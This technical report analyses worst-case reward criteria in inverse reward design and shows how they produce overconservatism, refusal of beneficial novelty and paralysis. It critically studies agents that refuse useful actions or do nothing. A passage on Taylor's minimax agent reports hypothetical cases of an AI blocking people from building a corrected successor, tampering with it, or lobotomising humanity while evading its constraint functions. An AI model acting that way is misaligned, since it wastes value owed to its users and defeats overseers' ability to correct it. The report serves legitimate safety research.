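# Overconservatism, inaction and paralysis under worst-case reward criteria

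## What is a worst-case reward criterion, and why would an agent use one?

A worst-case reward criterion is a rule for choosing between plans when an agent is unsure what its designers wanted. The agent holds several candidate reward functions, evaluates each plan under every candidate, and picks the plan whose lowest value is highest. Decision theorists call this the maximin rule. AI safety researchers are interested in it because designers often specify the wrong objective, and an agent that plans for the least favourable reading of an objective is less likely to cause a disaster by following it literally. The same agent may also reject useful actions or do nothing.

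### Rewards, features and policies

The Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential decisions. An agent moves between states by taking actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states that results from following it. The agent looks for a policy that maximizes the total reward along the trajectory.

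Researchers often build the reward function from features, which are measurable properties of a state, such as whether a patch of ground is grass. If $\phi(\xi)$ is the list of feature totals along a trajectory $\xi$, and $w$ is the list of weights given to the features, then the reward is $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, the sum of each total multiplied by its weight. For a given set of features, the designer's choice of weights determines the reward function.

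Choosing good reward weights is hard. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay off the grass where it can. She considers grass and dirt but not lava. When the robot later meets lava, it drives straight in because her weights don't penalise lava.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward over outcomes provably ends in catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. In their model the danger comes from the agent's competence. A clumsy coding agent on an energy grid, for example, would struggle to get a change accepted, let alone do serious harm. The designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to specify a safe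 reward outright. These results hold only under the model's conditions. The remedy that Marklund and colleagues consider is to limit the agent's capabilities. A worst-case criterion instead changes how the agent interprets the reward.

### Inverse reward design

The agent needs a set of alternatives to the reward it received and some idea of how probable each one is. Inverse reward design supplies both. It starts by treating the function the designer wrote, called the proxy reward, as evidence of what she meant rather than as the definition of it. Each candidate for the intended reward is a reward hypothesis, and the set of candidates is the hypothesis space. If rewards are linear, each hypothesis is a list of weights.

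What makes the proxy informative is the setting in which Alice wrote it. She had a training environment $\tilde{M}$, real or imagined, and she settled on proxy weights $\tilde{w}$ that made the robot behave well there. So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that the proxy produces behaviour in the training environment that is good by her true weights $w^*$:

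$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})$ is the designer's model of how the agent will behave when it optimises the proxy, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing proxies. At $\beta = 0$ she writes them at random, and the agent learns nothing from them. When $\beta$ is large, she almost always writes one of the best proxies.

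Bayes' rule then turns this around. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average feature totals that the proxy produces in training. The probability of a hypothesis $w$, given the proxy, is

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

where $P(w)$ is the prior, the probability the agent gave the hypothesis before it saw the proxy. The result is the posterior. The term $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written, and it stops a hypothesis from looking good merely because it gives high reward to everything. Computing it exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One approximation has a pleasant interpretation: the agent behaves as though it had watched $\beta$ demonstrations with feature totals $\tilde{\phi}$ and had inferred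 the reward from those.

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava total is zero on every training trajectory, whatever proxy Alice writes. In the formula, the lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of $\tilde{Z}(w)$, so it drops out. If the prior treats the weights as independent, seeing the proxy doesn't change the agent's beliefs about lava. Lava is a novel feature, meaning that it was absent when Alice wrote the proxy. Her function may give lava a weight of zero because she left it out, but the proxy gives the agent no reason to favour that value, since a function with a huge penalty on lava would have produced the same behaviour in every test she ran.

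This is what the method is for. The posterior is narrow about the trade-offs that Alice tested and wide about everything else.

### From the average to the minimum

The textbook thing to do with a posterior is to maximise expected reward. With linear rewards, though,

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[w^\top \phi(\xi)\right] = \mathbb{E}[w]^\top \phi(\xi)$$

so the agent plans exactly as it would if it were certain that the mean weights were correct. All the information about spread disappears. If the prior on the lava weight is symmetric around zero, the mean is zero, and the robot crosses lava as though it cost nothing. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP (2021) that in practice maximising the expectation does not come out very different from optimising the literal proxy. It is common practice all the same: as *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) notes,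 methods that infer a posterior over rewards from demonstrations often go on to optimise the mean reward or the single most probable one.

In an invented example, reaching the target adds 20 to the agent's reward and each cell of dirt it crosses subtracts 1. One route crosses five cells of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses twelve cells of dirt. The agent considers three reward weights for lava equally probable.

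| Plan | Lava = −50 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +50 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lava | −35 | 15 | 65 | 15 | −35 |
| Take the detour | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the mean crosses the lava. An agent that looks at the last column takes the detour, and that is the worst-case criterion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weight vectors $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and choose

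$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

For each plan, the agent finds the sampled hypothesis that gives the plan its lowest reward, then chooses the plan whose lowest reward is highest. The minimum covers only the sampled hypotheses, not the whole hypothesis space. Hadfield-Menell's (2021) dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore relates the rule to value at risk, a financial measure based on a low percentile of the possible outcomes.

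The table uses staying put as its reference point, an outcome assumed to have value zero under every hypothesis. Without a reference point, the worst case can depend on arbitrary constants. Adding a constant to every reward in one hypothesis doesn't change which plans are best under that hypothesis, but it can change which hypothesis gives a plan its lowest value. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed totally because arbitrary constants were determining the minimum. Staying put is also the fallback in the table, meaning what the agent does when nothing else passes the criterion.

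Hadfield-Menell argued in an interview with Daniel Filan that designers know catastrophic failures and dead ends exist, and that risk aversion lets them use this knowledge without specifying a prior for each kind of failure. Filan had pressed him on the expected-utility objection that if lava is probably terrible, the prior should reflect that, and the mean will then account for it. Hadfield-Menell partly agreed. Filan also pointed out that fatter tails on the prior would not be enough if they were symmetric, because windfalls would balance the disasters. Something has to make the disasters count for more.

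An agent can be cautious about novelty without using maximin, because the caution can come from its prior. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep Bayesian averaging but let the agent believe that rewards might go as low as some large negative number $-L$, when the true rewards all lie between 0 and 1. An agent that has seen consistently high rewards then expects little gain from a novel scheme and a large possible loss, and it hands control to a trusted mentor when its predicted value falls below a threshold. Maximin instead puts this asymmetry between gains and losses into the decision rule, where it applies to every uncertain feature, including the ones no designer thought to be pessimistic about.

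Infra-Bayesianism, a generalisation of Bayesian reasoning, also offers a more principled case for a worst-case criterion. It separates ordinary probabilistic uncertainty from Knightian uncertainty, where an agent has no good grounds for assigning probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that when all of an agent's models may be wrong, the posterior average may be the wrong quantity to optimise, and a guaranteed lower bound is more useful. An undetermined lava weight looks a lot like a case of Knightian uncertainty. The prior on it is mostly a convenience (the inverse reward design work uses a Gaussian, which Hadfield-Menell put down to laziness), so an average over that prior is arbitrary in the same way.

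The set of hypotheses need not come from a posterior. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a fixed correlation $r$ with the proxy on the states and actions that a known reference policy visits, and they train an agent against the worst of them. On those states and actions, the problem reduces to maximising the proxy minus a penalty that grows as the agent departs from the reference policy and is heavier when $r$ is small. In five test environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case reward than those from an earlier method that also penalised departures. However, the correlation places no limit on the reward where the reference policy never goes, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. Unvisited states are therefore treated much as lava is in inverse reward design,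 though the mathematics differs.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design combined with worst-case planning in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer's training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The true reward favoured reaching the target quickly, staying off grass and avoiding lava, but the proxy reward omitted lava. The baseline robot optimised the proxy literally. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched a lava cell.

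Two proof-of-concept conditions give the robot a ready-made indicator for each type of terrain. In the side-effects condition, lava is missing from training. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot has two sensors that agree throughout training, but at test time lava registers as grass on one and as the target on the other. Weights on either sensor explain the proxy equally well, so a worst-case planner heads for a target that both sensors detect.

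Two further conditions are more realistic because the robot has no lava indicator. It sees only 50 noisy numbers generated by each terrain type, not the type itself. The designer intends rewards of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, she fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of raw observations. In the other, she trains a classifier on the three known terrains and applies her weights to its output.

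The robot that used inverse reward design touched lava less than the literal robot in both proof-of-concept conditions, and the results with raw observations were essentially the same. The task was much harder for every method with classifier features. A classifier that distinguishes only three terrains has a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as target, and using its output instead of the raw observations makes the posterior harder to infer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the advantage over the baseline as substantial, but they plot the rates without giving the numbers in the text.

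That is decent evidence that the mechanism works as designed in a small world with linear rewards. But the experiment doesn't show how much the robot loses by being cautious, because a robot that never left its starting square would have had a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that their planner would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava.

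### Refusal, overconservatism and paralysis

A lava count can be the same for several kinds of behaviour that the robot's owner would value very differently. In the table above, the worst-case agent refuses one option and takes the detour, but still reaches the target. If the intended lava weight was −50, the refusal was correct.

Overconservatism means forgoing an action that is good under the reward the designer intended because it is bad under some other hypothesis about the reward. If lava was harmless, the detour lost the agent 7 points, and if lava was worth +50, it lost 57. One such loss may be tolerable. An agent that makes this kind of choice at every turn is overconservative in general, and although it keeps working, it delivers only a fraction of the value it could have.

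If the detour is blocked, crossing the lava still has a minimum of −35 and staying put still has zero, so the agent stays put. This is paralysis, the extreme case, in which no action except the fallback passes the criterion. Only the available alternatives have changed, not the agent's beliefs or its rule.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, ran risk-averse planners on a 12-by-12 grid while a simulated person answered questions about the reward. With two of the planners, including one that used the worst case over 100 sampled rewards, the robot preferred to stay near its starting cell. Liampas calls the general failing "blindness to success", in which the agent passes up routes that are safe enough and highly rewarded, and may ignore its goal altogether. With a milder planner, which subtracted the variance of the reward from its average, the loss was large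 while the agent was unsure of the reward and shrank abruptly once the answers had nearly resolved that uncertainty. That counts as temporary overconservatism, since more information was enough to get the robot moving towards its goal.

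## Why does the criterion reject beneficial novelty as well as harm?

A worst-case planner scores a plan with a novel feature by how bad the feature might be, regardless of how good it might be or how probable that is. The planner therefore rejects unfamiliar benefits for the same reason it rejects unfamiliar hazards.

### The shortcut

Suppose an agent has a known route to its target that is worth 10 under every reward hypothesis. There is also a shortcut, worth 16 before counting one cell with a novel feature. If $w$ is the weight on that feature, the shortcut is worth $16 + w$. A worst-case agent refuses the shortcut whenever

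$$\min_w\,(16 + w) < 10, \quad \text{that is, whenever some hypothesis has } w < -6$$

Now suppose $w$ is +30 with probability 0.99 and −30 with probability 0.01. The expected value of $w$ is 29.4, so the shortcut is worth 45.4 on average, more than four times as much as the known route. Its worst case is −14, so the agent refuses it. The table covers different beliefs the agent could have about $w$.

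| Belief about $w$ | Shortcut, average | Shortcut, worst case | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 (99%) or −30 (1%) | 45.4 | −14 | Known route |
| +3,000 (99%) or −30 (1%) | 2,985.7 | −14 | Known route |
| +30 (1%) or −30 (99%) | −13.4 | −14 | Known route |
| 0 (99%) or −7 (1%) | 15.93 | 9 | Known route |
| +30 (1%) or −5 (99%) | 11.35 | 11 | Shortcut |

The agent makes the same choice if the upside is a hundred times larger, or if the probabilities are swapped, which turns a good bet into a near-certain loss. When $w$ is either 0 or −7, the agent gives up an almost certain gain of 6 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses a similar case to argue against maximin as a general rule. One option yields 7 or 6, the other yields 15 or 5, and maximin selects the first. If the better outcome of each option has probability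 0.99, that choice is arguably absurd, unless there is an important threshold between 5 and 6.

With no third option, the agent would take the known route even if it were worth −13 under every hypothesis, because −13 is better than −14. Liampas describes a related danger for planners that penalise variance. If every intended action is uncertain and the penalty is heavy enough, an agent may instead choose an action that it is certain is harmful.

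### Lower bounds and upper bounds

By contrast, a reinforcement learning agent that can experiment usually inflates its estimates in uncertain regions so that it will go there and collect data, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. An agent that scored the shortcut by its upper bound would value it at 46 and take it even if −30 had probability 0.99. This optimism is useful when the agent can observe the result and recover from a bad one. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't collect more data, so pessimistic algorithms lower the estimates instead. The resulting policy avoids poorly covered regions "even if the true value in those regions might be high".

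An agent using inverse reward design is closer to the fixed-dataset case. Its only evidence about what the designer wants is the proxy reward, so crossing the novel cell would not teach it how the designer values the cell.

Maximin ignores both the size of the upside and the probabilities here, while other rules consider one or both. Minimax regret considers the upside. The agent works out how far each plan could fall short of the best alternative, then picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. The known route falls short by 36 if $w$ is +30, and the shortcut falls short by 24 if $w$ is −30, so the agent takes the shortcut. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Clarke favour minimax regret as a precautionary rule because it gives some weight to forgone benefits, while Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst case. Hansson has a point,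 because minimax regret also ignores probabilities, and the agent would take the shortcut even if −30 were 99% likely.

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) defends a rule that uses both. A risk-avoidant agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight smaller than the probability of getting it. If the weight is the probability squared, the shortcut scores $-14 + 0.99^2 \times 60 \approx 44.8$, so an agent can be quite averse to risk and still take it. With the probabilities swapped, the shortcut scores about −14 and the agent refuses. Maximin is the extreme case in which an improvement counts for nothing unless it is certain. Buchak considers a wide range of attitudes to risk reasonable, but not every one. For example, she calls it overly cautious for someone to choose law over music if they value success as a musician ten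 times as much as success as a lawyer and have a 0.98 chance of succeeding in music.

The refusal is also not a failure of training. Liampas took the phrase "blindness to success" from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022), where it describes a different problem. In that paper's maze, the short path to the target passes a zone where a guard sometimes demands a heavy payment, and a longer path avoids the guard. The longer path is best by the agent's own risk-averse criterion, but a learner that updates only on its worst 5% of episodes doesn't learn it, because it mostly sees runs that met the guard or never reached the target. Greenberg and colleagues fix this by starting the training without risk aversion and introducing it gradually. The shortcut example has no comparable problem to fix, because the criterion ranks the known route highest,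 and a better optimiser would therefore refuse the shortcut more reliably.

### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a pot of gold too. In their paper's opening example, the robot does head for a pot of gold, but only because its designer, Alice, included gold in the reward. If she had never thought of gold, the robot would go around any it came across.

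The inference leaves the prior unchanged on the weights for unseen lava and unseen gold. If the two priors are the same, no decision rule that relies only on those beliefs can both avoid the lava and collect the gold. With a symmetric prior, an agent that maximises average reward drives over whichever is in its way, including the lava, while a worst-case agent avoids both and misses the gold. To tell the two apart, the agent needs new information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected to come from follow-up questions to the designer.

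Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a version of this. In each of $T$ rounds, an agent sees an input and either commits to an existing policy or abstains, which always gives a reward of 0. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$ from the familiar case, and committing always gives a reward of either 1 or $1 - LT$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which rewards can change with distance. The agent can't tell which without committing, because abstaining doesn't reveal the reward it gave up. If the policy is harmful, a single commitment loses $LT - 1$. If it is beneficial, never committing loses $T$. Both losses grow linearly with $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round shrinks to zero.

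The Lavaland experiment could not have detected the problem, because lava was the only unfamiliar terrain on the test maps. A robot that could recognise gold would have scored no better than one that avoided everything unfamiliar. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) leave a similar gap in *Learning to Be Cautious*. In one of their tasks, a simulated car learns to drive with obstacles only in the ditches, then meets obstacles on the road. The more pessimistic agents drive more slowly and hit fewer of them. But Mohammedalamen and colleagues deliberately define no reward for the novel setting and judge the behaviour qualitatively. If the obstacles had been harmless, the slow driving would have looked just as good. Liampas, by contrast, measures how much less reward the cautious planner earns than one that knows the true reward function, and this measure includes missed benefits.

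### Why more training data of the same kind doesn't help

If Alice gives the agent more data by testing her robot on a thousand more maps of grass and dirt, it will become surer of how she trades one off against the other. But it will learn nothing about lava, which is missing from the new maps too. Raising $\beta$ has the same limitation, since it only adds imagined demonstrations of lava-free routes. More generally, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when an agent infers rewards from expert behaviour, several reward functions can explain that behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations.

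An exception can occur when the prior links the features. For instance, if it includes an assumption that no terrain matters much more than any other, data about grass can narrow the range for lava. But the agent is then relying on an assumption that is false for lava.

More training data can even make an agent more likely to refuse. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards from images of handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned a reward of 1, and an action they describe as asking for help always gave 0.25. They then tested the agent on images of clothing. When it planned for one image at a time, their most pessimistic agent asked for help on 89% of the clothing images but only 2% of new digits. In a variant with slightly noisy rewards, they trained the networks on 1%, 10% or all of the digits. With 1%, more pessimistic settings didn't make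 the agent ask for help more often, because the networks had not yet learned that help gives a reliable reward. With 10%, more pessimistic settings did increase requests for help, and the effect was stronger than with the full set. Similarly, until the agent is sure that the known route is worth 10, that route may have a lower worst case than the shortcut.

Even data about the novel feature may not be enough. Suppose the agent watches its designer walk across the novel cell several times. The hypothesis $w = -30$ becomes much less probable, but under an exponential likelihood like the one in inverse reward design, its probability never reaches zero. A minimum over the whole hypothesis space still includes it, so the agent still refuses. Planners that take the minimum over a sample will usually stop drawing the hypothesis once it is improbable enough, so whether they refuse depends on the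 number of samples.

### When refusal is justified

Refusal is often what the designer wants. Liaw and Plaut let the reward for committing fall without limit but cap it at 1, because a single action can be catastrophic while gains "typically saturate". For example, a self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. They show that if the inputs' expected distance from the familiar case is infinite, there is a reward function under which every algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret.

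The shortcut example doesn't have this structure, since $w$ can rise as far as it can fall. If the bad value changes from −30 to −4,000 and the probabilities stay the same, the shortcut's average drops to 5.7, and an agent that maximises the average also refuses. The break-even point for that agent is a bad value of −3,570. Between −3,570 and −6, it takes the shortcut and the worst-case agent refuses, so the size of the loss alone can't justify the refusal.

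*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving extra attention to bad outcomes. Someone may be unable to assign precise probabilities and so decide as though the probabilities were unfavourable, or may simply give worse outcomes more weight. The first reason is the better one for novel features. Nothing in the training data supports the 0.99 in the example, so an agent isn't foolish to distrust the average of 45.4.

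Nobody can list every bad outcome in advance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of models of the world. Given an assumption about those models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause unprecedented events, even if the designers can't specify which ones worry them. This guarantee is valuable, but it also applies to unprecedented successes.

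The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Gardiner's four conditions, which draw on John Rawls, for when maximin is reasonable: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. All four plausibly hold when an unfamiliar patch of ground might destroy the robot and an adequate detour is available. For the shortcut, they hold only if −14 is unacceptable and an extra 36 hardly matters. An automated planner is most likely to violate the realism condition, since a Gaussian prior gives some probability to every penalty, however absurd.

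Whether refusing the shortcut was a mistake in hindsight depends on the intended weight $w$. If $w$ was above −6, refusing gave up $6 + w$ in reward, which is 36 when $w$ is +30. If $w$ was −30, refusing earned 24 more than taking it would have. The intended weight is enough to determine whether the refusal was overconservative by definition, but it doesn't show that the agent decided badly given what it knew, just as a homeowner whose house never burns down was not wrong to buy insurance. Criticising the decision itself also requires knowing whether there was evidence for the probabilities, whether the agent could have recovered from the loss, and whether its alternative was good enough.

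How often the agent faces the choice also matters, because, as Buchak points out, repeating a gamble reduces its risk. If the agent took a hundred shortcuts, each across an unrelated novel feature with the odds in the example, it could meet five bad cells and still collect 4,300, compared with 1,000 from the known routes. Refusing all hundred would be hard to defend. But if all the shortcuts cross the same feature, they share a single unknown $w$, so the crossings turn out all good or all bad, and repetition multiplies the stakes without reducing the risk.

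## When does caution become complete inaction?

An agent that refuses a shortcut can still take the known route, but a paralysed agent has only its fallback. Jessica Taylor pointed out that paralysis could occur in her own design for a reduced-impact AI, which was meant to avoid making things worse according to any utility function its designers might really have. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, so here it serves as a reward hypothesis.

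### Taylor's minimax agent

Taylor's agent has a set $V$ of utility functions and chooses the policy

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{v \in V}\ \mathbb{E}[v(X) \mid O; \pi]$$

where $X$ is the outcome and $O$ is a list of observations that the designers program in. The designers first shift each function so that its expected value is zero if the agent shuts down. Shutting down is therefore both the fallback and the reference point. Because it guarantees zero, the agent never picks a policy with a minimum below zero, so it acts only if no function in the set loses out in expectation.

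The agent uses its observations to work out which universe it is in. Without them, it could favour one function over another in our universe and do the reverse in some other possible universe, and neither function would lose on average. The guarantee also depends on what the agent knows. If the designers know that a bridge is rotten and the agent doesn't, a plan to cross it can meet the criterion under every function and still look terrible to the designers. Taylor therefore wants the agent to have all the information its designers have, but she worries about this requirement because people can't write down everything they remember. The agent also has to estimate how the world would go without it, which depends partly on how likely people are to build a friendly AI anyway.

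Taylor's example of paralysis is a set that contains both a function $v$ and its negative, $-v$. Suppose $v$ rises with the amount of electricity people use. Switching on a lamp raises $v$ and lowers $-v$ by the same amount, so the minimum falls below zero and the agent leaves the lamp off. If the lamp is already on, the agent leaves it on, because switching it off would lower $v$.

She claims only that the agent *might* be unable to do anything except shut down, and she is right to hedge. A policy that leaves expected electricity use exactly where it would have been scores zero under both $v$ and $-v$, so it is acceptable if no other function in the set gives it a negative score. But the minimum score can't rise above zero while $v$ and $-v$ are both in the set, so such a policy can at best tie with shutting down.

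Stuart Armstrong had described a similar design in *Creating a satisficer* (2015), using a veto instead of a minimum. One agent designs an AI to pursue a modest goal $u$ while keeping some other quantity $v$ low, without knowing what $v$ is. A second, hypothetical agent wants $v$ high and decides whether the AI gets built. An AI that satisfies both should achieve $u$ and leave everything else roughly alone. Taylor suggested in the comments that two agents could hold vetoes, one favouring $v$ and the other $-v$, but observed that the agent favouring $-v$ would then block an AI whose only effect on $v$ was to raise it by one.

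A symmetric prior includes both $v$ and $-v$ among the candidate human values, even though nobody would deliberately list both. A Gaussian prior centred on zero, for example, gives every list of weights the same probability as its negative, and the proxy reward does not break this symmetry for a novel feature. If a plan differs from the fallback only in the amount of a novel feature, the agent therefore faces the same situation as in Taylor's example.

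Taylor also considers adding a small multiple of a goal $u$ to the minimum:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \left(\epsilon\, \mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid O; \pi, u] + \min_{v \in V} \mathbb{E}[v(X) \mid O; \pi, v]\right)$$

This lets the agent act again, but it also allows some loss. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and a policy improves $u$ by 50 over shutting down, the agent will accept a loss of up to 0.5 under the worst-affected function. A smaller $\epsilon$ lowers that limit. But Taylor warns that the agent may not shut down promptly once it learns that $u$ was the wrong goal. It may have reduced the values of some functions in $V$ while pursuing $u$, and it might then try to raise the lowest of them, which she says could be quite dangerous.

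### Two objections

A commenter on Taylor's proposal asked what happens if one of the functions is a mistake. The agent may predict that people will notice the mistake and build another AI without that function. It then has a reason to stop them, or to tamper with the new AI so that it keeps the function. Taylor replied that the zero point is the outcome if the agent shuts down, and in that outcome people go on to build the later AI. A plan that prevents this scores below zero according to the later AI's values, so the agent will reject it unless those values are missing from its set.

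That exception is large. In her comments on Armstrong's design, Taylor noted that if no function in the set comes close to human values, an agent could destroy what people care about without changing the expected value of any function. For instance, it could lobotomise everyone if its functions could not describe minds. Armstrong answered that removing human opposition would make almost any goal easier to achieve, so agents with other goals would notice the change. Taylor still thought the AI could get round this by handing the world over to a randomly chosen goal, with the odds set so that almost every function kept its original expected value.

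So a designer who wants protection has a reason to make the set of functions broad, but each added function can also block a plan. I don't see how Taylor's reply avoids this, since it protects the later AI's values by letting them block plans.

The same commenter worried that a function scoring far below the others would take all of the agent's effort. Taylor replied that setting every function to zero at shutdown mostly prevents this, but one function might still be much harder to raise than the rest and so take more resources. For example, suppose a unit of effort raises one function by 10 or another by 1, and the agent has 11 units. It spends one unit on the first function and ten on the second, so both reach 10. If no amount of effort can raise the second function, the minimum stays at zero however much the agent could raise the first. The commenter suggested a rule that starts closer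 to a sum and approaches maximin as the agent's resources grow, and Taylor wondered about a softened minimum.

### The mixture condition

Opposite pairs are a special case of a general condition for paralysis, which follows from the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory. The derivation here is original to this report, not Taylor's.

Suppose there are $n$ reward hypotheses, each shifted so that the fallback scores zero. A plan's scores form a list $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, and $S$ is the set of lists the agent can achieve. Assume that $S$ is closed, bounded and convex. Convex means that if the agent can achieve two lists, it can also achieve any weighted average of them. This is true if scores are expected values and the agent can choose between plans by tossing a weighted coin.

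Let $q$ be a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. A weighted average of a plan's scores can't be lower than the lowest score, and it equals the lowest score when all the weight is there. Taking the minimum over hypotheses is therefore the same as taking it over weights, and the minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to change places:

$$\max_{s \in S} \min_i s_i \;=\; \max_{s \in S} \min_q\, q \cdot s \;=\; \min_q \max_{s \in S}\, q \cdot s$$

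The fallback scores zero, so these quantities are never negative, and the fallback is maximin-optimal exactly when they equal zero. The right-hand side is zero exactly when some $q$ gives $q \cdot s \le 0$ for every achievable $s$, which means that an agent averaging the hypotheses with weights $q$ could not improve on the fallback. The fallback is therefore maximin-optimal exactly when it is optimal for some weighted average of the hypotheses.

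These weights do not depend on the posterior. In the lava example with the detour blocked, putting all the weight on the hypothesis that lava is worth −50 makes staying put optimal, however improbable that hypothesis is. Equal weights on $v$ and $-v$ give a mixture in which every option is worth zero, so the fallback is as good as any other.

Rescaling a hypothesis doesn't affect the condition. If all of one hypothesis's scores are multiplied by 1,000, a smaller weight on it compensates. Scale can change which plan the agent picks when several pass, but not whether the agent acts at all.

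Now take two plans, $a$ and $b$, and two hypotheses.

| Choice | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan $a$ | +4 | −1 | −1 |
| Plan $b$ | −2 | +3 | −2 |
| Toss a fair coin between them | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Fallback | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither plan passes alone, but the coin toss guarantees an expected score of +1 under either hypothesis. The condition gives the same answer. With weight $q$ on the first hypothesis, plan $a$ averages $5q - 1$ and plan $b$ averages $3 - 5q$. The fallback would be optimal only if neither average was positive, which requires $q$ to be both at most 0.2 and at least 0.6. That is impossible, so the agent acts.

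If a third hypothesis scores both plans −1, the coin toss also scores −1 under it, so the agent does nothing. The agent can also be paralyzed when each plan is good under at least one hypothesis and no hypothesis scores both negatively. This happens if the third hypothesis instead scores $a$ at −3 and $b$ at +1. The agent must then choose $a$ with probability at least 1/3 to avoid a loss under the first hypothesis, but at most 1/4 to avoid one under the third. A mixture with weight 0.4 on the first hypothesis and 0.6 on the third gives both plans an average score of −0.2.

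### Why the coin matters

The coin toss in the example comes from decision theory. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) explains it with two urns of 100 balls each. One has 49 white balls and 51 black, and the other has an unknown mixture. A cautious person may prefer to bet on white from the known urn, with a 49% chance of winning, because either colour might be rare in the other urn. But as Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961, the person can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on from the unknown urn. The chance of winning is then 50%, whatever the urn contains.

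The agent has to commit to the toss, though. Once the coin has landed on $a$, the lowest score is −1 again, and an agent that reapplied the criterion then would take the fallback. If the agent can't randomise at all, paralysis comes more easily, because one hypothesis is enough to rule out a plan, and it can be a different hypothesis for each plan. In the table, two hypotheses are enough to stop the agent.

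Doing both plans one after the other has a similar effect to the coin. If their scores add up, $a$ followed by $b$ is worth +2 under each hypothesis. But the planner's score for the sequence depends on where it takes the minimum. The inverse reward design paper describes two versions, one that takes the minimum over the whole trajectory and one that takes it separately at each time step. The per-step version adds −1 and −2 to get −3, so the planner stays with the fallback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this version more conservative, since the worst case can come from a different hypothesis at each step.

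### Moving the zero

So far the fallback has scored zero by construction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in an appendix that the choice of zero point can change what a worst-case agent does. Their agent chooses between two actions with features $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. Subtracting $\phi_2$ from both sets the second action's features to zero and leaves the difference between the actions unchanged, so an agent that maximises the average chooses as before. For a worst-case agent, the second action now scores zero under every hypothesis, while the first scores $w^\top(\phi_1 - \phi_2)$, which is negative under any hypothesis $w$ that scores the second action higher. The agent therefore takes the second action unless the first scores higher under every hypothesis in the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this clearly undesirable, because the zero of a feature encoding is usually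 arbitrary.

Plans $a$ and $b$ show the effect in numbers, for an agent without a coin.

| Outcome set to zero | Lowest for $a$ | Lowest for $b$ | Lowest for staying put | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying put | −1 | −2 | 0 | Stay put |
| Plan $a$ | 0 | −6 | −4 | Plan $a$ |
| Plan $b$ | −4 | 0 | −3 | Plan $b$ |

The agent's beliefs are the same in every row. Its two hypotheses rank every pair of options in opposite orders, so the agent chooses whichever option is assigned zero reward.

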